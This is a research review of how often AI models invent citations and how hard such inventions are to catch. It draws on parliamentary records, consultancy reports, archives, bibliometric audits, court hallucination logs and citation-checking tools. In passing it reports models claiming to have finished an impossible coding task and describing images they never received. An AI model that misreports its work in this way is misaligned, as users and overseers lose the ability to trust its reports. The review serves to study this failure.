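The largest published trial on legislative documents measured the quality of summaries. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which summarizes bills for Congress, tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee on June 25, 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards. Legis1 reports a total of 3,000 AI-generated summaries. Both numbers could be right if CRS generated several summaries of some bills.

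The result is weak evidence of how often models fabricate. The standards covered accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so a summary could fail for being muddled or slanted without containing anything false. Summarizing a bill also doesn't require a model to cite other sources. Because the texts of bills are free, the low pass rate doesn't show how models perform when a source is hard to open. The trial began about two years before the hearing, so some of the models were probably well out of date by then.

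CRS mainly wants help with bills that never reach a floor vote. Few people are likely to read those bills closely, so an error in a summary of one could go uncorrected longer than an error about a famous law.

### False material inside the record

Parliaments also publish evidence from outsiders, and some of it now contains false claims generated by AI. *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* describes a submission by accounting academics to an Australian Senate inquiry into the consulting industry. The academics had used Google Bard, an early chatbot, which generated false claims that KPMG had a role in a wage-theft scandal at 7-Eleven and that Deloitte had advised a bank on a scheme to defraud its customers. The Senate published the claims under parliamentary privilege.

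Officials had no routine way to spot such passages at the time, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. Downie (2026) reports in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that a later Senate inquiry, into climate misinformation, also found AI-generated fake content in some of the submissions.

These submissions are real documents, so a researcher could cite one with the correct title, date and quotation and still repeat a false claim. An ordinary citation check would not catch the error. A reader would have to check the submission's own evidence.

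### Reports that cite invented sources

Most documented cases involving grey literature are real reports with invented references. In the Newfoundland and Labrador staffing report, Deloitte's false citations supported claims about virtual care, recruitment strategies, financial incentives and the effects of COVID-19 on health workers. A Deloitte spokesperson quoted in Slaw said AI "was selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The company said its corrections would not affect the findings.

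Slaw's columnist suspects that someone wrote the text first and then used AI to add or revise the citations. If so, this would have made fabrication more likely, because the model may have been asked to find sources that do not exist. Someone who starts from the literature can drop a claim when they find no support for it.

Deloitte also partially refunded the Australian government for a A$440,000 report on which it had used AI (Simon Willison, 2025). According to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the repayment was A$97,587.11, the final instalment of the contract. The news outlet NOTUS found at least seven non-existent sources in the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report, according to Gizmodo.

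We cannot tell from these cases whether models invent grey literature more often than journal articles. The false references in the Newfoundland report were to research articles, the kind of source reporters can most easily look up. An invented internal report or consultant's memo in the same bibliography might have gone undetected, because failing to find such a document is weak evidence that it was invented.

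A government document can also escape scrutiny because few people read it. In December 2024 and May 2025, the Parole Board of Tasmania imposed conditions barring Susan Neill-Fraser, on parole after 13 years in prison for murder, from asserting her innocence through the media. A breach could have sent her back to prison for seven years. The board relied in part on a document by its secretary that cited nonexistent court decisions. In September 2026 the state conceded that the conditions were invalid, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared them so, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that the state's attorney-general has asked the board for an explanation.

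Most Australian judgments are free to search online, so the cited cases were not especially hard to check. Even so, the first of the conditions had been in place for about 21 months. Whether anyone catches a fabrication depends both on how hard the cited source is to find and on who reads the document that cites it.

### Invented reports

There is much less evidence that models invent grey literature itself. Kalai and colleagues give an example of three chatbots getting the title of a doctoral dissertation wrong, but this is a single anecdote. In *DPP v GR*, the Law Reform Commission's report was real and only the quotations were false. Walters and Wilder's comparison of publication types mainly covered books, articles and chapters.

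The closest measurement for grey literature may come from economics, where much research circulates as working papers before journal publication. Naser describes a test by Buchanan and colleagues in which more than 30% of GPT-3.5's citations across economics topics did not exist. Reliability fell as the prompts became more specialized. This fits the pattern for obscure topics in other fields, but it does not show that citations to working papers are less reliable than citations to published articles on the same subject.

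Some grey literature would be fairly easy to test. The National Bureau of Economic Research, for example, numbers its working papers and lists them online, so a researcher could check whether almost any citation to the series is real. Comparing those citations with citations to journal articles on the same topics would show whether the type of publication matters. The comparison would reveal little about the hardest cases, such as a report that a government department printed once and never catalogued.

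### Requests for records that do not exist

Archives have begun to warn readers about records invented by chatbots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps archives in Geneva, says in its *Important notice* that models may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano gives two examples of invented sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository".

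The notice does not give the number of these requests or compare them with requests for real records. Its claim that chatbots "cannot indicate that no information exists" is also too strong. Models can decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in about half of its responses in Topaz and colleagues' test, though many still guess.

The ICRC is more careful, and says a search may fail because the citation is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or a chatbot invented it. Some real documents are also temporarily unavailable because the ICRC has sent several series of records to an outside company for digitization. Readers can't consult these in Geneva until they return, though they may be able to use microfilm or microfiche copies of some series.

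Searching for an invented journal article can also take a lot of work. Library of Virginia (2023) describes how a reference librarian and another searcher looked for an article that was missing from the print and digital versions of the journal cited. They searched WorldCat and JSTOR, a large collection of academic journals, and then went through printed bibliographies and the endnotes of the author's other books. Searchers can at least look through the issues of the journal that an invented article cites, but they have no similar way to check for an invented letter in a box of family papers unless an archivist has listed everything in the box.

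The Library of Virginia's 15% estimate is for questions that ChatGPT generated, not for invented sources, and some of those questions may be about real sources. Sarah Falls of the library says the invented citations include published works and unique primary documents.

Requests to libraries and archives are also a biased sample of the sources models invent. People can look for a popular book themselves, but they have to ask an archive about an unpublished letter. So hard-to-find sources would be overrepresented in these requests even if models invented every kind of source at the same rate.

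Public libraries receive many requests for invented books, which are among the easiest sources to check. The reference librarian Eddie Kristan told the news site 404 Media that such requests began after the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022. They increased in summer 2025 after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried an AI-generated reading list that credited real authors with invented titles. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports a similar rise in Michigan. Library reports therefore seem to depend on what each library collects and who writes to it at least as much as on what models tend to invent.

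Falls suggests, according to Gizmodo, that people often don't believe a librarian who tells them a record does not exist. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources before sending a request and to say whether a source came from AI. It will probably also limit the time staff spend on verification. A time limit is reasonable for a library with limited staff, but it would leave more requests unresolved and make estimates of how many cited fabricated sources less certain.

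### Paywalled articles

A paywall usually hides an article's text but not its citation details. Free indexes such as PubMed list the title, authors and journal, and often include the abstract. A model can therefore learn to cite a paywalled article without training on the full text. If paywalls matter, they should lead models to misrepresent real articles more than to invent articles. By contrast, a model has nothing to learn from when an archival record is uncatalogued.

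There is only indirect evidence on whether models invent more sources when the literature is paywalled. Naser's finding that models favor open-access papers covers only real papers, and those papers were also heavily cited. A paywall doesn't reliably indicate that an article's text is missing from a model's training data, because authors post free drafts of many subscription articles and some publishers license their text to AI developers.

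There is better evidence on whether models invent the contents of material they have not been given. OpenAI removed images from prompts and asked its models questions about them. Its o3 model answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures are secondhand, from Hetzscholdt's post, an essay written by Claude.

No model can determine what a deleted image showed, so better knowledge cannot explain the gap between o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 must have been better at detecting that the image was missing, or more likely to report it. The essay gives a similar comparison from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered nearly the same share correctly (24% and 22%), but o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

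A paywalled article is harder to handle than a deleted image, because the model often receives part of it. A link may return an abstract, an opening paragraph or a login page. Hetzscholdt's essay describes similar failures with uploaded files, such as a scanned PDF with no readable text or a long document that the software cuts off. The software may pass the result to the model without an error message, and the model then fills in the rest from the file name, the prompt and what such documents usually contain. If the model has the abstract, it can summarize the article's real findings and then add an invented sample size, which would be more convincing than an entirely invented summary.

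Readers without a subscription could confirm that the article exists and compare the summary with the abstract, but they could not check the sample size, a quotation from the discussion or a number in a table. The paywall that kept the text from the model would also prevent these readers from finding its errors, much as the misplaced notice did with the House hearing.

Researchers could measure this with paywalled articles that they can read and the model cannot. They would ask some questions that the abstract answers and others that only the full text answers, then ask the same kinds of questions about free articles with similar citation counts. If models invented answers to the full-text questions more often for paywalled articles, but did equally well on the abstract questions for both groups, the cause would be access and not obscurity.

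GPT-5's improvement on missing images may not carry over to other tasks or later models. In one outside test that the essay cites, GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The essay recommends that AI products report which parts of a document the model received. A reader could then tell if a summary covers the full article or only its abstract before deciding whether to pay for the full text.

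## Audits of published papers and court filings

An audit can give a fabrication rate because it checks the references in a whole collection of documents. Case reports can't, because nobody knows how many documents the known failures came from. But an audit covers only references that authors kept, that no editor or reviewer removed, and that the auditors can check. Logs of court cases, by contrast, include only fabrications that somebody caught.

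### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

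The researchers first searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large scholarly databases, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed unmatched references that did not look academic, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or if several papers cited the same title. An invented reference that several papers had already cited could therefore count as real.

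Many of the references that still had no match were real. Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline instead of judging each reference. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted only the later increase as fabrication. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

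Comparing with 2021 handles unresolved citations better than a rule for individual references can. A real but unindexed conference paper would have had no match in 2021 either, so subtracting the 2021 baseline removes such papers. This works only if authors still cite about the same mix of sources. If they now cite more real works that the databases lack, the excess includes some of those works.

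| Collection | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The rise was steepest from mid-2024. If the trend continued after August, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. The SSRN rate is probably the least certain, because a count of 767 at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references that month, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

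SSRN holds many working papers, but its high rate describes the papers that contain the citations, not the sources they cite, so it isn't evidence about citations to grey literature. The rate may mostly reflect how often authors use language models. Social science and computer science had the highest rates, and other research has found AI-assisted writing to be especially common in both. Within arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabrications (correlation 0.44).

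Most of the affected papers have only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks work poorly when each paper has so few fabrications. A reviewer who checks five references at random from a list of 40 has a 12.5% chance of finding the only invented one.

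### Inexperienced authors and prominent names

Zhao and colleagues found that papers with fabricated references tended to have last authors who had published less than those of other papers from the same field and time. Up to 2022, these last authors had published about 62% fewer papers in the arXiv and bioRxiv comparisons, 73% fewer for SSRN and 27% fewer for PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher fabrication rates than large teams.

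Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may find it harder to recognize an invented reference because they know the literature less well. In that case, the difficulty of checking affects which fabrications authors keep, regardless of what the model tends to invent. They also suggest that younger researchers may adopt language models more readily, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing new and experienced authors whose papers show similar signs of AI-assisted writing would help separate the two explanations.

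Author names in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers credited in comparable real references. Fabricated references also credited researchers with male names somewhat more often.

Models don't necessarily fabricate most when they try to cite famous work, even though their fabricated references favor prominent authors. Dahl and colleagues found that when models misidentified an opinion's author, they often named the same few well-known justices. A model that can't recall an obscure paper may likewise attach a familiar name to an invented title. People writing papers may also be quicker to doubt and remove a reference to someone they have never heard of, which could add to the effect. The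 real references in the same papers also favored prominent authors.

### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that their fabrication rate had reached 2.2% by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were evidently rejecting weak papers that also tended to have invented references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated citations in submissions passed moderation.

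To see how many fabricated references journals catch, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the fabrications remained in the published versions. The true share could be lower if some of the unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, because journals would have been right to keep those.

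Fabrication was only slightly less common in more prestigious journals. It was most common in the lowest-impact tenth of biomedical journals and least common in the highest-impact tenth. In between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Neither survival figure is broken down by type of source. If fabricated references survive because they are hard to check, the ones removed between preprint and publication should have named well-indexed journals more often than the ones that stayed. Both versions of these papers are public, so someone could compare them, but they would first have to identify the fabricated references, which the baseline method doesn't do.

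### References with an identifier

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) confirmed fabrications one by one in *Fabricated citations*, an audit in *The Lancet*. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarize its method and results in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The audit covered about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and began with references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. A reference counted as fabricated if its identifier did not match the work described and its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Automated filters and hand checks then removed false alarms.

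The audit found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Some of the citations may have come from paper mills, which sell fake research papers, or from deliberate manipulation, rather than from language models.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive, evidently scaled up from the 10% sample, is 8,140 for August 2025 alone, about twice the *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years. The *Lancet* audit reports confirmed fabrications, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate a statistical excess that may include some real works.

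The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which probably explains part of the gap too. Of the 125.6 million references in the papers it covered, 97.1 million had one, so 28.5 million went unchecked. Publishers often add identifiers automatically by looking references up in a database, and a lookup for an invented paper will usually find nothing. Language models sometimes supply false identifiers themselves, as Linardon and colleagues found, but the audit would have missed any invented reference without one. Fabrications may therefore be more common among the unchecked references than among the checked ones.

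### Conference papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited 17,842 papers from the three main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, including their workshops, and found that 295 had at least one fabricated citation. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). More than half of those 275 came from EMNLP, the last of the conferences that year, where the rate was 3.7%.

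A count of failed lookups would have been an unreliable measure of fabrication. Automated matching flagged 4,104 of the papers' roughly 742,000 citations, in 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked these 2,950 papers by hand and found fabricated citations in only one in ten. Many of the other flags came from scanning and parsing errors. About 5% of papers with a single flagged citation contained a fabrication, compared with all of those with nine or more.

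Computational linguistics is unusually easy to audit because a free online archive, the ACL Anthology, holds nearly all of the field's conference papers. Sakai and colleagues relied on this archive. They considered only citations that mentioned one of the field's venues or arXiv, so they would usually have missed an invented psychology article or government report. They also stopped checking a paper after confirming one fabrication, so their results show how many papers were affected, not how many citations were fabricated.

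Badalova and Mayr report that the organizers of ACL 2026 found during final checks that more than 100 accepted papers cited works that do not exist.

*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education papers, has a similar restriction. Its researchers tried to match 113,588 references from several conferences and journals to records in the ACM Digital Library, a large computer science archive. They found no match for 73,968, many of them presumably real works from other publishers, and searched further only for the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue. At the field's largest conference, they confirmed three fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

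One fabricated reference gave pages 36–42 of a volume in which no article begins on page 36. The audit's strict rule would not catch an invented school district report, because such a report has no volume to check.

### What falls outside the audits

| Audit | What it checked | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | References that looked academic | Unmatched references that did not look academic |
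| *The Lancet* | References with a DOI or PubMed number | 28.5 million references without either |
| Sakai and colleagues | References that mentioned computational linguistics venues or arXiv | Most references to other sources |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | References with suspicious authors, or that seemed to cite the field's own venues | Other references with no match in the ACM archive |

These choices are sensible because each restricts the audit to references for which a failed lookup is evidence of fabrication. But they also exclude most of the sources this question is about. Reports, theses and official documents often have no DOI and almost never have a PubMed number. A filter designed to discard non-academic references, such as real ministry reports, would probably discard invented ones too.

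Zhao and colleagues' filter cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, so it removed about 2.6% of all references, more than the estimated fabrication rate in any of the four collections. Nearly all of the removed references may be real web pages, news stories and reports, but if one in twenty were invented, they would add about 0.13 percentage points to the overall rate, a third of the arXiv rate.

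Zhao and colleagues expect fabrication to be more common and harder to detect in government reports, legal filings and journalism than in science. They reason that these fields have weaker indexes and less review. This is plausible, but their data include no such documents, and they don't separate the number of fabrications people make from the number they fail to catch.

Researchers could extend this method to the discarded references by sorting them into reports, theses, news stories and web pages, and comparing the unmatched share of each before and after ChatGPT. Reports would be the most informative, because authors have probably begun to cite many more real web pages about AI, which would raise the excess for web pages even without fabrication.

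### The log of court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions ChatGPT had invented for the other side's brief. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the main public log of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A barrister's separate log for the UK had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

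For a case to enter Charlotin's database, someone must first notice the error. A court or tribunal must then discuss it more than in passing and find, or at least imply, that a party relied on invented material. (Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.) Finally, Charlotin must learn of the decision through a referral, a targeted search or automated extraction.

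Fabrications can go unrecorded at each of these steps. A judge may ignore a suspicious citation without mentioning it, or the parties may settle before anyone checks the brief. Robert reports that the database covers the United States especially well because court information is more accessible there.

The totals also depend on when people started looking for cases. Langham's (2026) *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* counts 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. Charlotin began the database in April 2025 and had to find earlier cases afterward, so the real rise may have been less steep.

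### Mostly invented cases

Charlotin labels each error by type, such as fabrication, false quotation or misrepresentation, and by the material involved. The materials include case law, "legal norms" (statutes and rules), legal scholarship, and exhibits or submissions. Nobody appears to have published totals by material, but partial counts suggest that invented case law is the most common error.

Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found invented cases or citations in 91% of the database's 342 American entries up to October 2025. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found that fabricated citations were the most common problem in a catalogue of more than 400 incidents.

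Eighteen consecutive entries in the database, dated April 24 to May 8, 2025, give a rough idea of the split. Fourteen involved invented decisions by courts or other tribunals, and one involved an invented statute. Another recorded fabricated citations without specifying the type of source, and two involved only real law that was misquoted or misread. None involved an invented scholarly work, although Charlotin has used the label for scholarship in later entries.

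This is surely partly because lawyers cite cases more than anything else. A fair comparison would divide the number of invented cases by the total number of cases cited, and do the same for reports. The database has neither total because it contains only filings with errors.

Courts are also unusually well equipped to check case law. In one of the eighteen entries, a search of Westlaw, Lexis and PACER failed to find a cited decision. In another, a New York judge "tried, in vain," to find the plaintiff's cases. The Israeli judge who exposed the invented statute had searched the internet and legal databases for it.

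A paywall does less to hide a fabricated case from a judge who has a subscription. In *Benjamin v. Costco*, a lawyer cited five invented cases, three of which had only Westlaw numbers. The federal court could look those numbers up, but a member of the public would have had to pay. Checking is harder for opponents without lawyers. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, the other side cited four cases that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal awarded a business owner CA$500, calling his research "an utter waste of his time".

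Judges have no comparable database for checking whether an unpublished consultant's report or a letter in a private archive exists. They also have less reason to check, because such documents, unlike some earlier decisions, never bind the court. Fabrications of this kind are less likely to lead to a written ruling, and the log includes only those that do.

The log could even shrink while the number of errors stays the same. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That may be right, but the errors may also be getting harder to catch. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. A simple lookup would not expose these errors.

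### Equal fabrication, opposite counts

A simple calculation shows how much catching errors can distort the evidence. Suppose people cite published court decisions and internal reports 1,000 times each, and 50 citations of each kind are fabricated. People catch 80% of the fabricated citations to court decisions, which are easy to check, but only 20% of those to internal reports, which are hard to check.

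| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fabricated | 50 | 50 |
| Caught and logged | 40 | 10 |
| Not caught | 10 | 40 |

The model fabricated court decisions and reports at the same rate, 5%. Someone who reads the log would conclude that models invent court decisions four times as often as reports, and someone who counted every surviving fabrication would conclude that they invent reports more often.

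If a share *f* of *n* citations is fabricated and people catch a share *d* of the fabrications, the log contains *n* × *f* × *d* fabrications and the documents still contain *n* × *f* × (1 − *d*). Calculating *f* from either number requires knowing *d*.

Audits of published papers come closer to counting all the surviving fabrications, but still miss some. If the auditors in this example also detect 80% of the easy fabrications and 20% of the hard ones, they will find 8 of the 10 surviving court decisions and 8 of the 40 surviving reports. They would then see no difference between the two kinds, even though the documents contain four times as many invented reports as invented decisions. If they excluded reports, as the large scientific audits mostly do, they would find none of the 40.

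The large share of case law in Charlotin's database is therefore weak evidence against the idea that models fabricate most where checking is hardest. At the catch rates above, the two kinds would appear equally often in the log only if a model invented 200 of the 1,000 reports, four times the rate for court decisions. For the same reason, a document in which many fabricated citations to obscure reports had escaped detection would be weak evidence for the idea.

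Researchers could correct the counts if they knew the catch rates. One way to estimate these rates is to have two people check the same documents separately. If one finds 40 fabrications, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

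Estimating the total number of fabrications from two checkers' findings works only if the checkers miss fabrications independently. They often won't when sources are hard to check, because if one person can't tell whether a report is invented, the other probably can't either. Both would then find mostly the same easy fabrications, and the estimate would be too low for the sources that matter most here. Planting a known number of fabrications in test documents avoids this problem because the total doesn't have to be estimated.

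## Automated citation checkers and the sources they cannot reach

Conferences have begun to run software that looks up every reference in a submitted paper. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, rejected submissions with confirmed fabrications but also found a significant rate of false alarms. If the false alarms are mostly real works that are hard to find, anyone who relies on such software will overestimate how often models fabricate obscure sources.

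### From a reference list to a verdict

CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues built for *GhostCite*, is a typical checker. It splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. This step often goes wrong because authors format references in many ways and often omit DOIs, as a publisher's representative explains in Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026). CiteVerifier then searches for the title in its own stored results, the computer science index DBLP, Google Scholar and the open web. If every search fails, it uses a language model to split the reference again, in case the first split was wrong, and repeats the search.

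CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the title is more than 90% similar to one the program has found, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of references from real papers scored at or below that threshold, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models. The program labels all such references invalid, whether it found a poor match or none.

Xu and colleagues ran an automated citation checker on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530 citations, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. They found that 51% were real academic works and 19% were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. Another 136 had wrong details, such as a garbled title. The assistants could not trace the remaining 603, about a quarter of those flagged.

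The program did much better on reference lists that models had written. In a hand check of 400 of its flags on these lists, 392 were correct. Most of the difference probably comes from how common fabrication is in each collection. About half of the model-written references were invalid. Nearly every reference in published papers is real, so even a small error rate there produces more false alarms than correct flags.

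The 603 untraceable citations may also include real documents. One is to a 2018 article on detecting malicious hardware that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues suspect that such citations refer to internal or restricted papers but still count them as "ghost citations", so their count does not distinguish confidential reports from invented ones.

### How missing records inflate the fabrication rate

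In the earlier example of 1,000 citations, 50 of them fabricated, a checker that counts every citation it cannot find as fabricated would overstate the true rate of 5%. It would report about 10% if its index contained 95% of the real works, and 43% if its index contained only 60%.

If *f* is the true fabrication rate and *c* is the index coverage, the measured rate is

*m* = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*).

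Suppose the well-covered works are journal articles and the others are government reports. The model would seem to fabricate reports more than four times as often as articles, even though it fabricated 5% of each. The checker alone would have made fabrication look more common where checking is harder.

A researcher who knows an index's coverage can correct the measured fabrication rate with the formula *f* = 1 − (1 − *m*)/*c*, where *f* is the true rate, *m* is the measured rate and *c* is the coverage. But few people know what share of all government reports an index contains. If the coverage could be anywhere from 57% to 70%, a measured rate of 43% would be consistent with any true rate from zero to about 19%.

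In their audit of scientific papers, Zhao and colleagues accounted for unknown coverage by subtracting the failure rate from before chatbots. This works well when the index is nearly complete but understates fabrication when the index is missing many sources. In the example, if coverage were 60% and the model fabricated 5% of the citations, the failure rate would rise from 40% before chatbots to 43% after. The increase would be only 3 percentage points because some fabrications would replace real citations that the search would have missed anyway. Dividing the increase by the coverage gives the correct 5%. Zhao and colleagues hardly needed this correction because they had matched nearly all of the academic references.

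These formulas assume that a search never finds a fabricated work. That assumption is becoming less safe, since Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of nonexistent works have stub records in Google Scholar. Database matches can also be wrong, as Naboulsi's hand check showed.

### Errors planted in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short excerpts with known errors, to test checkers on legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the model-written case holdings from Dahl and colleagues' work that they had checked in Westlaw.

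They tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without tools for searching CourtListener and the web. GPT-5 did best, finding 82.8% of the errors with the tools and 63.1% without them. However, more than half of the passages it flagged with the tools were false alarms. The table compares GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, when both had the tools.

| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Qwen3.5-27B |
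|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 96.8% |
| Case name and number that do not match | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misstated content | 84.0% | 49.6% |

The smaller model was nearly as good at the first two checks, which usually need only a lookup, but much worse at those that require reading the opinion. Both models missed most of the wrong pinpoint citations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to official page numbers being available only in Westlaw and Lexis for many cases. That is probably much of the reason, but they planted errors only in citations that CourtListener could find, and some opinions there have page markers. The models may have missed some of these markers.

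That choice also limits what the perfect score on nonexistent citations shows. The researchers created these fakes by changing a volume, page or reporter name to an implausible value, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". The test therefore contains few, if any, invented trial-court orders with believable Westlaw numbers, which would be much harder to detect.

The test excerpts included 129 genuine citations that CourtListener lacked. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as false, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.9% and GPT-5 24.0%. So a model can catch almost every planted fake and still reject most of the real cases missing from its main database.

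GPT-5 made fewer of these mistakes because it looked elsewhere, as it did for *Alamar Ranch*. Still, it confirmed fewer than half of the 98 citations it did not flag. Liu and colleagues give the number confirmed as 24 in the main text and 41 in an appendix. GPT-5 never checked some citations, often because they had unusual formats or came from less standard sources, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The researchers also could not find a few of the briefs' original citations in Westlaw but were not confident that the cases were invented, so they did not penalize a model for either answer.

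Failed searches took up many of GPT-5's steps. It had 30 steps for each excerpt and reached that limit on 36.7% of excerpts. When a search failed, it often repeated the same query instead of concluding that the citation was false.

### A free database that software cannot use

Liu and colleagues contrast the American system with Canada's, where the nonprofit database CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot expect the same of people without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription.

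As Liu and colleagues note in their companion article, CanLII does not allow automated agents. A Canadian citation may therefore take a person a minute to check for free but be out of reach for an open-source checker. How hard a citation is to check depends on who or what is checking it, so a list of "hard-to-check" sources made for people may not match one made for software.

### Asking a model to judge

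Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models whether each of 100 references, half of them valid, was real. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. GPT-5 accepted only 8 of the 50 valid references. ERNIE, a model from Baidu, had the highest accuracy, 56%, but only because it rejected almost everything.

The models may have worked largely from memory, because Xu and colleagues turned on web search through an outside service, and that setting may not have activated each developer's full search tools. The references, which came from the hand-checked collection, may also have been harder than typical ones if the valid ones included real works that CiteVerifier had failed to find.

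Kim and colleagues tested newer models on references to papers from major machine learning conferences. The faulty references included invented works and real works with wrong details. Without any lookups, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of the real references and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a better balance, catching 91% of the faulty references and wrongly flagging 15% of the real ones.

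Database access helped the models catch more errors but led to more false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty references without lookups and 97% when it could search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each of these databases lacks many real papers. With a different lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43%.

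Models also tended to reject real papers they were unlikely to have seen in training. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate without lookups was 76%. Two Claude models trained on more recent text stayed at 12% or below, although Kim and colleagues could not rule out that these models had memorized the papers. The same lack of knowledge that leads a model to invent an obscure reference may also lead it to reject a real one. If so, when a model both writes and checks references, both errors would make obscure sources look less reliable.

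If 2% of the references in a collection are faulty, only about one in six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, despite its low false-alarm rate. A test of the checker *CiteAudit* had a similar result for GPT-5.2, another general-purpose model. The model caught about 78% of 467 fake citations from published papers but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 real ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

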